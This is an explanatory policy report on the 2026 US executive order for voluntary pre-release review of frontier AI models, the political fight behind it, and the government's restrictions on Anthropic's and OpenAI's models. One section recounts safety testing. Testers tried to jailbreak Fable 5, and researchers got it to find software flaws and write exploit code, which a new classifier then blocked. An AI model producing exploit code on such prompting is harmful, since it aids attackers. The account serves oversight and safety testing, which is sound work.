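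A larger omission is that Chinese developers learn partly from American models through distillation, which cannot begin until a company releases the model. If a share *s* of Chinese progress depends on new American releases, the net loss from pausing training during reviews is roughly (1 − *s*) × *n* × *d*. If *s* were one third, the 90-day loss from three 30-day waits would shrink to 60 days. If American development continued during the review, the lead inside the laboratories could grow a little, because Chinese developers would have to wait for the release.

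Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows the value of *s*. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder says Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the charge, since a copied model might do well on familiar tasks and badly on harder ones. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had trained for the public benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of distillation.

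Parrack gives another reason to think the United States could slow down without falling behind China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. In the table's worst case, a company works for about 58% of the year. At 1.9 times the speed, it would still do slightly more research than its Chinese rival.

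That result looks too optimistic. If American research were almost twice as fast, the lead should have been growing, but most measurements up to the summer showed it steady or shrinking. The likely explanation is that catching up is easier than leading, because followers can copy models and ideas that already work. Parrack's figure applies to companies at equal capability, so it leaves out this advantage. He is more persuasive when he says a slower pace would give companies time to secure their models against theft.

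As AI takes over more of the research, each month may bring more progress than the one before, so a month's delay in 2028 might set the US back further than a month's delay in 2026. A slowdown is also riskier if only one country accepts it. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands argues that Washington would need to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. That condition is reasonable for a long pause, but it seems excessive for a 30-day review that lets development continue.

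### Is China in the same race?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on Chinese industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than the single race implied by Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins." This fits the evidence on adoption, where cheap, open models do well without being the most capable. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a discussion from June 2026, likewise treats the two countries as having different strategies. If China mainly wants AI to spread through its industry, a month's delay to an American model would help it little.

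This view has limits. Chinese developers use computing power sparingly partly because they cannot get enough chips, and they might well try harder to build the most advanced models if they had more. Moonshot and DeepSeek both compared their newest models with the best American ones, which suggests they want to catch up. Beijing's priorities may also differ from those of Chinese companies, just as Washington's differ from OpenAI's.

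China also makes its own developers wait. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must also keep generated content in line with "core socialist values". Further rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. But the 2023 measures do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China. Much like the June order, they delay release but not development.

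China's rules focus on the content models produce for the public, while the American review focuses on hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among its concerns about DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but did not refuse any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. Chinese regulation shows that a government can require approval before a public launch and still have developers only months behind the frontier. Because it addresses different risks, it does not show that Beijing would accept an American-style safety check.

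Critics of describing AI competition as a race worry that it leads officials to treat every safety measure as help for China. Trump's postponement of the May order fits that worry, but people promoting the race idea also lobbied against the order, so it is hard to tell how much the idea mattered and how much their lobbying did.

People who use the same language can also favor caution. Anthropic writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and argues on that basis against helping China catch up, but its chief executive has also called for a slower pace. Sullivan, too, wants the United States to stay ahead, but not at the expense of safety. People who agree that the United States is racing China can still disagree about reviews, because they differ on how long a review would take and whether an accident would do more damage than the delay.

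## Why was the signing of an AI order called off in May 2026, and what was signed in June?

President Trump called off the signing on May 21, 2026, the same day David Sacks reportedly phoned him to object. On June 2 he signed nearly the same order. The main difference was that the government could have a new model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft. Some accounts describe the episode as a victory for Sacks, and others as a victory for Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who wanted the order signed. The similarity between the two texts supports the second view, although officials who wanted compulsory reviews had lost before Sacks called.

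### How the draft became voluntary

Wiles led the drafting after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Scott Bessent, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part. The dispute between Bessent and Cairncross began early in this work, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

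The early ideas were much stricter than the order Trump eventually signed. Officials considered requiring developers to give the government early access to new models. Some wanted to make review a condition of federal contracts, according to *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026). The contract condition would have been easier to defend in court, since the government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to impose duties on companies in general.

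By May 4, the New York Times was reporting that the White House might create a review process and had described some of its plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two days later, Kevin Hassett said companies should release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Sacks and Wiles both played this down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

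Compulsory approval was already losing support by then. The Star's *US prepares AI security order that omits mandatory model tests* (2026), another Bloomberg report, said the draft now emphasised voluntary participation. This change was the largest retreat of the episode, but it drew little public attention and came well before the White House planned a signing ceremony.

Officials also disagreed about which part of the government should do the testing. On May 5 Commerce's CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later, according to a source who spoke to Axios, CAISI staff were told to take the web page down and given no reason. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry. Trump's trip to Beijing that month delayed the order further.

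Most of the resulting draft concerned the government's own defences. Civilian and military agencies were to protect their networks, and CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for finding flaws. The Treasury was to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws. The draft gave companies no new duties. They could ask whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

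Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, called this about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. Frazier was not a neutral judge, since he had proposed something similar with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, but the text supports his description.

### The week of the ceremony

The White House began giving industry officials details of the order on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Industry officials had been pressing for the 90 days to be reduced to 14, according to three people cited in Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. One source said the industry had also asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The version described on Tuesday largely granted this second request by giving the NSA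 the final say on which models counted.

The industry was not united against the order. OpenAI supported it, and an unnamed White House official later said all the companies had agreed to follow the voluntary process, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. That official was defending the plan and may have mistaken polite cooperation for agreement.

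On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office the following afternoon. Sacks began raising objections that night. The White House cancelled the ceremony on Thursday, about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*). He did not say which parts he disliked, and a Bloomberg report that week, in Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), noted that he did not specify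 any changes he wanted.

### Who persuaded him?

The evidence of an intervention is strongest for Sacks. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had reviewed the order that week and seemed generally happy with it, but then called the president on Thursday morning, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and "derailed it". Two other people also described his intervention. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.

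The official had reason to blame Sacks for upsetting a plan that colleagues had spent weeks on. But Bloomberg and Axios also reported that Sacks objected directly to Trump, and the reported arguments match what he was saying in public. On his podcast earlier in May, he accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said government approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist" because Anthropic was already withholding the model. He also said that "doomers" wanted to use the scare to build a permanent bureaucracy (Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). He told Fox Business that Chinese models would have similar hacking skills within about six months, so the government should strengthen its systems now. This may explain why he apparently did not object to the parts of the order about the government's own defences.

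The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are much less certain. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had convinced Trump not to sign. Musk called this false on X and said Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. He said he still did not know what the order contained. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after the decision.

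Timing could explain some of the conflict between these accounts. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. If Trump decided early on Thursday, Musk and Zuckerberg could have spoken to him later that morning without influencing the decision. But Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* says that Musk and others worked through officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. Such lobbying would not have required a call to Trump, and it is harder to reconcile with Musk's claim that he did not know what was in the order. No outlet has published a record of the calls, so it is safer to say that people familiar with the events say Musk and Zuckerberg played a part in the decision, and that Musk and Meta deny it.

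Another explanation is that too few chief executives could attend. Four people told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason for the delay. The invitations had gone out a day ahead, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send less senior people. Nextgov's sources also mentioned absent chief executives. Attendance was evidently a problem, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the text or why the text then changed. He also signed the final version without a ceremony, so an audience was not essential.

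Trump may not have needed much persuading. One person told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* quotes an administration source who said that settling the infighting mattered only "if it gets Trump to yes". Sacks most likely gave a reluctant president an argument about China that he was glad to use, and the thin guest list probably made the signing easier to cancel.

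### How the order came back

Some officials treated the decision as temporary. One told Politico, according to The Daily Beast, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed", and added that "a clause here or there" might change. That was a good prediction, although Politico also reported at the time that the talks were "back to square one".

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a framework forever, because their models would keep getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording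 on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day.

The companies therefore seem to have influenced both decisions. In May the administration heard that 90 days was too long, and over the next week and a half it heard that some kind of order was unavoidable. These positions are compatible, because a company may prefer a short, predictable review both to a long one and to having no settled procedure. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar argument after the cancellation, writing that without an order the government would keep getting access to models privately, on terms that officials set case by case.

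### What changed in the text

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the leaked draft in full, and the Federal Register contains the signed version, Executive Order 14409. They are better sources for the review period than the news reports, many of which loosely describe it as 90 or 30 days before a model's public release. In both texts, the figure is a maximum ("up to") and is counted back from the date a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which normally comes before public release.

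| | May draft | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Which models count | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set with a classified benchmark; the NSA director decides | Same |
| Which agencies design the tests and framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and the director of NIST | Same, except that officials consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
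| Voluntary? | Yes; the section does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Yes, in the same words |
| What happens after a bad result | Not stated | Not stated |

The other differences are copy-edits. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies the same two changes. Adding the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, looks minor, since NIST's director already answered to him. It may still have mattered to officials fighting over testing, because it required the designers to consult Lutnick's office.

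The comparison also casts doubt on part of the credit that Sacks received. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day review period, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause against licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). But the leaked draft was already voluntary, covered only advanced models and contained the clause word for word. Of the points credited to Sacks, only the shorter review was a change made between May and June. He may have won the others during earlier drafting.

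### Does a 30-day review delay a release?

Sacks praised the signed order and called the shorter review period a "game changer", because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases" (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). Whether the review delays a release depends on how a company releases its models. A developer that runs the review alongside its own final tests might lose no time.

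A developer that would otherwise release its model straight to the public could lose more than a month. The law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the partner stage comes after the government's 30 days and usually before public release, which can lengthen the delay. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for eight weeks and the public still had no access. If a company gave the government 30 days of access and then followed the same schedule, its model would stay off the market for at least 86 days, compared with at least 146 under the May draft.

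The cut helped the companies because ninety days is a long time in this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether CAISI could review many models at once, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six released within three months. In May, Axios also raised the question of whether the draft would let a developer share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests during the American review. The signed order does not answer this, but a shorter wait makes it less important.

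### What the order can and cannot do

The order gave agencies 30 days for most of the work on network defences and the clearinghouse, and 60 days to design the benchmark and the review framework. The White House denied in a post on the day of the signing that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to the law firm alert *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

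The order also postpones the question of what officials should do if a review finds that a model is dangerous. Mitchell had reported on May 20 that the draft would do the same. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked what the government planned to do with a model it got 30 days early. He pointed out that, unlike a researcher's report of a software flaw, access to a model does not give the vendor something specific to fix.

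Under the order, officials and the developer choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can start repairs. This works if the danger is that hackers will use the model against systems with known kinds of weakness. It would do little if testers found that a model behaved unpredictably, because giving it to more organisations might then make things worse.

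Choosing partners also gives the government some influence over competition, because partners with early access gain an advantage over rivals without it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, nevertheless repeats Wiles's assurance that the administration does not pick winners and losers. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the effect on competition was worth accepting, but they worried that the public could not see the benchmark behind the decisions.

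The clause against licensing stops officials from using the review framework as a legal basis for compulsory approval, but does not forbid them from using other laws. A later provision preserves whatever authority Congress has already given to each agency. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the wording of the order when it restricted Anthropic's models under export law ten days later, even though the effect was close to what the clause seemed to rule out. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt pressed into a "voluntary" review would need some other legal ground to sue.

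### Defeat or first success?

Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the order. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that those who want the fastest AI development still dominate. According to the paper, most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. The CSIS analysts doubted that developers would change their behavior.

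WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance whose position is closer to the industry's, agreed. He considered the 30 days a "minor win" for technology companies, but wrote that the government would still set the standard for covered models and that there was still a fear that the voluntary system would become compulsory. He concluded that Sacks perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war".

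Law firms mostly saw a change of direction. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but said it "builds significant institutional architecture". Law firms sell advice on new rules, so they have some incentive to emphasize change. Ropes & Gray also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release, which overlooks CAISI's earlier agreements.

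Critics outside the administration disliked the order for opposite reasons. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was not really voluntary and expected officials to use it to gain control over other aspects of AI.

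The June order gave some members of the oversight camp what they wanted, but not others. Steve Bannon and his fellow signatories wanted compulsory testing, which officials had also considered in April and early May, but the order did not include it. Wiles and Bessent, who were working for a voluntary review by the time the White House planned the ceremony, got one. The review period was shorter than in the May draft, but the text was otherwise almost unchanged. This was their first formal success, because Trump had now personally approved government testing of frontier models and given agencies deadlines for organising it. CAISI's agreements had no such backing, as the removal of its web page in May showed.

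Sacks gained 60 days for the companies, which mattered to them commercially. He could reasonably call that a success, but it answered only one of his three reported objections. The other two still applied, because companies were already cooperating and a later president could still try to make the reviews compulsory. CSIS may well be right that the order would not change what the leading developers did, but it did affect what Bessent could do next. Talks with China about a similar framework had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy, and a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that Bessent could now begin to explore them.

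## How voluntary is the government's review of new models?

No law requires a developer to show the government a new model or wait for its answer, and the White House says it does not approve releases. Yet within four weeks of the June order, the Commerce Department's letter had led Anthropic to switch off two models, and two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its newest one. OpenAI disliked the request but complied. A company could legally refuse, but at considerable risk, because the government buys its products and can restrict its exports overnight.

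### The national security memorandum

On June 5, three days after the June order, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It sets terms for suppliers but does not require anyone to submit a model for review. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have shown a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

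These clauses closely match the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a federal court had issued an injunction against the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. The memorandum gives agencies a simpler way to drop a supplier by letting them end contracts "for convenience", even if the supplier has not broken any terms.

The memorandum is only indirectly connected with model review. A company that declined to show officials an unreleased model would not clearly violate any policy in the memorandum, but "pattern of conduct" is vague enough that the company's lawyers could not rule out a violation. Several developers had business to lose. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on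 AI* (2026).

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's planned launch on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman spoke to Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP then asked OpenAI to limit the release, an anonymous source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

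OSTP took part in the request even though its director, Michael Kratsios, publicly favours "flexible" policy. Officials in both camps seem to have been willing to hold back a model with hacking skills like those of Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits, while producing about a third as much text. It also reported that the model had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack.

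About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman was blunter in a memo to employees, writing that officials were approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported.

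OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and that it had agreed because this was the quickest way to a broad release. That release came on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light". The Center for American Progress cites that phrase as evidence that approval had become normal practice. Altman had written on launch day that the company had planned open access until the government stepped in, so the request delayed broad access by 13 days.

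Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in late June that the government's actions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". This was a fair description of that week, but the delay was short, with both companies' models back on sale within two weeks.

### One review, step by step

The most detailed public account of a review concerns Anthropic's Fable 5. It comes mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an obvious interest in showing that its model was safe. Much of the review also took place after release. But the Fable case is a better guide to how testing leads to a decision than GPT-5.6, because OpenAI described only its own tests of that model.

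1. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who tried to get around the model's safeguards. They found no "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.
2. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.
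3. The government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.
4. At 5:21 pm on June 12 Anthropic received Commerce's letter, which gave no details of the security concern, and suspended both models.
5. Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests than before.
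6. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".
7. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The early testing did not protect Anthropic. A developer can cooperate for weeks, launch its model and still lose it three days later. A licence would be much more useful to companies, because they would know what they were allowed to do until it was revoked.

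It is also unclear how the test results led to the decision. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another company could not test its own model against that standard.

Anthropic disputes that the Amazon report justified any restriction. When it repeated the work, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, Commerce stopped a product used by millions of people over a minor weakness. Officials could reply that there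 was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and Anthropic accepts that there wasn't.

The company has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. With a published threshold on such a scale, developers would know in advance when to expect government action.

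The public record names these models:

| Model | What the government did | When it became widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Took part in testing before release; required an export licence on June 12; tested new safeguards | June 9; again from July 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required an export licence on June 12; approved some US users on June 26 | Anthropic offered it only to selected partners |
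| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | Received previews for about a month; approved about 20 initial customers | July 9 |

Commerce had also reviewed a leading Google model by October, according to Curi. Commerce's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not make the tests transparent to the public.

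### Who decides which customers get a model?

On July 17 CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials were choosing which companies could use new models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly picked the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One of CNBC's two anonymous sources said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future launches.

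A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that companies chose freely whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that choices about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's statement is correct about the law as it applied to GPT-5.6, but it does not describe what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's experience, since the company changed the timing and scope of its launch at officials' request. "Entirely" is accurate only if a decision made under pressure still counts as the company's own.

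After lifting the controls, government officials kept blocking allied countries' access to the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again. Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On June 30 it said it was still coordinating with the government on adding partners at home and abroad.

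CNBC's sources said the new control over access was connected to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had launched three days earlier. One said that it would put the White House in charge of approving users. This claim has much less support than the claim that officials were vetting customers. Other outlets repeated it, but they were relying on CNBC.

Officially, Gold Eagle has a different job. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies with powerful models from all scanning the same program and reporting the same flaw while an equally important program goes unchecked. The June order directs it to coordinate the scanning, confirm reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils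 AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The order published in the Federal Register covers the choice of "trusted partners" in a separate section from the clearinghouse, so officials did not need a clearinghouse to influence who got a model. They may have combined the two tasks, since an organisation that repairs important software is a likely candidate for early access, or CNBC's source may have confused them.

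The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, started 12 days after the order's deadline. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws and setting priorities. The law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the clearinghouse was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it.

### Why do companies comply?

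Some cooperation began before companies had much to fear from refusing. OpenAI was working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. These testers can find problems a company has missed, and a favourable result may reassure customers. But neither benefit explains why OpenAI let officials vet its customers.

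The threat of another export letter like the one in June probably explains more. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Anthropic as the public example of what the US government could do. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the June letter. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval.

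Any developer could face the same treatment. Anthropic argues that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It meant this as a criticism, but it also explains the government's leverage, because officials could almost always find a reason to restrict a particular model if they wanted one. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary even of asking the White House to explain its policy, in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to the leading developers said they were "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

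Federal contracts also put pressure on companies, though perhaps less than the June memorandum suggests. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August companies were offering the White House ideas on safety partly to keep getting government contracts. But the government also needs the companies. The memorandum tells agencies to obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers, and other departments kept dealing with Anthropic after the Pentagon cut ties. Losing a contract also takes longer than losing an export permission, and it affects only part of a company's business.

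The companies also feared stricter rules. In early May, before the first version of the order collapsed, sources at the top developers said they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This reason applies less to Anthropic, which wants Congress to let the government block dangerous models. Its complaint in June was that Commerce had acted without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

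On the day Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic announced promises to the government that went beyond the June order. It would give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers and supply computing power for their research. Anthropic had favoured such testing for years, so it may have offered much of this willingly. But because of the timing, other developers could easily conclude that generous cooperation was one of the conditions for lifting the controls.

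Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, similarly complained of an "informal" system with no consistent rules. The arrangement resembled licensing in that companies waited for permission, but it was worse for them in other respects, because a licensing law would usually set out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

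### The unpublished framework

The framework due under the June order was supposed to end this improvisation. On August 3 an official said it was finished, but the White House would not release it, say how it would measure models or give a starting date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The White House also would not say who had seen the text, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

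The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go over it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, is the fullest account of the meeting. The White House confirmed that it would show the details only to the companies taking part. Some of those companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so describing it as "finished" may have been premature. Sean Cairncross, Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together.

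Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would leave out open-weight models. Two people who attended the meeting said this was the position for now. The June order contains no such exemption.

The exemption suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which belong to an alliance that opposes early restrictions on open models. A reasonable argument for it is that a review of American open models would leave similar Chinese ones untouched. But nobody can recall an open model after its release. The exemption does little harm while open models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones, but it would become a serious gap if an open model caught up.

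Before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter how it judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted clear public rules instead of changing instructions, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law. Trade groups had made a similar complaint in June. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some of the leading developers, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and warned against one-off licences. Khan called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials' earlier dismissal of the risks, which he said had kept the government from hiring the experts it needed.

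The critics' best point is that the review procedure is unpublished. Officials have good reason to keep the contents of a hacking test secret, but they could still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object. Secrecy about those matters mainly helps the companies that took part in the talks. A start-up whose next model might qualify for review has no way to prepare, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals alike.

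Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that the White House had created a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse once officials decide that its model is a security risk. The events of June support her view, but they involved only two developers, both of which wanted good relations with the government. A company with few federal contracts and few foreign customers might be harder to persuade.

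### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

By July some officials were considering a more formal arrangement, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the American securities brokers it regulates. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI version of Finra that month. A board of independent technical experts would review models under federal supervision. Developers would pay for the staff and computing power, and the organisation would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). These tests would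 cover more than the August framework, which measures only hacking ability.

Mark Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, lists Bessent, Google and Hassabis as backers of the idea in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan. Musk had reportedly lobbied against the May order, though he denies it. He may have found a body run by technical experts easier to accept than one run by officials.

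Such a body could solve some of the problems that appeared in June. It could pay testers more than the government does and update its tests without waiting for federal rulemaking. It could also publish its procedures and hear appeals. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported the idea mainly because AI changes faster than ordinary regulation can.

The same newspaper had published the opposite case a year earlier, calling FINRA and similar bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". On this view, private organisations should not exercise government power without being accountable to voters. Industry funding is another worry because the largest developers would pay most of the bills and might expect a say in the tests. David Sacks objects to any new AI regulator, and private funding would not remove the delays he fears.

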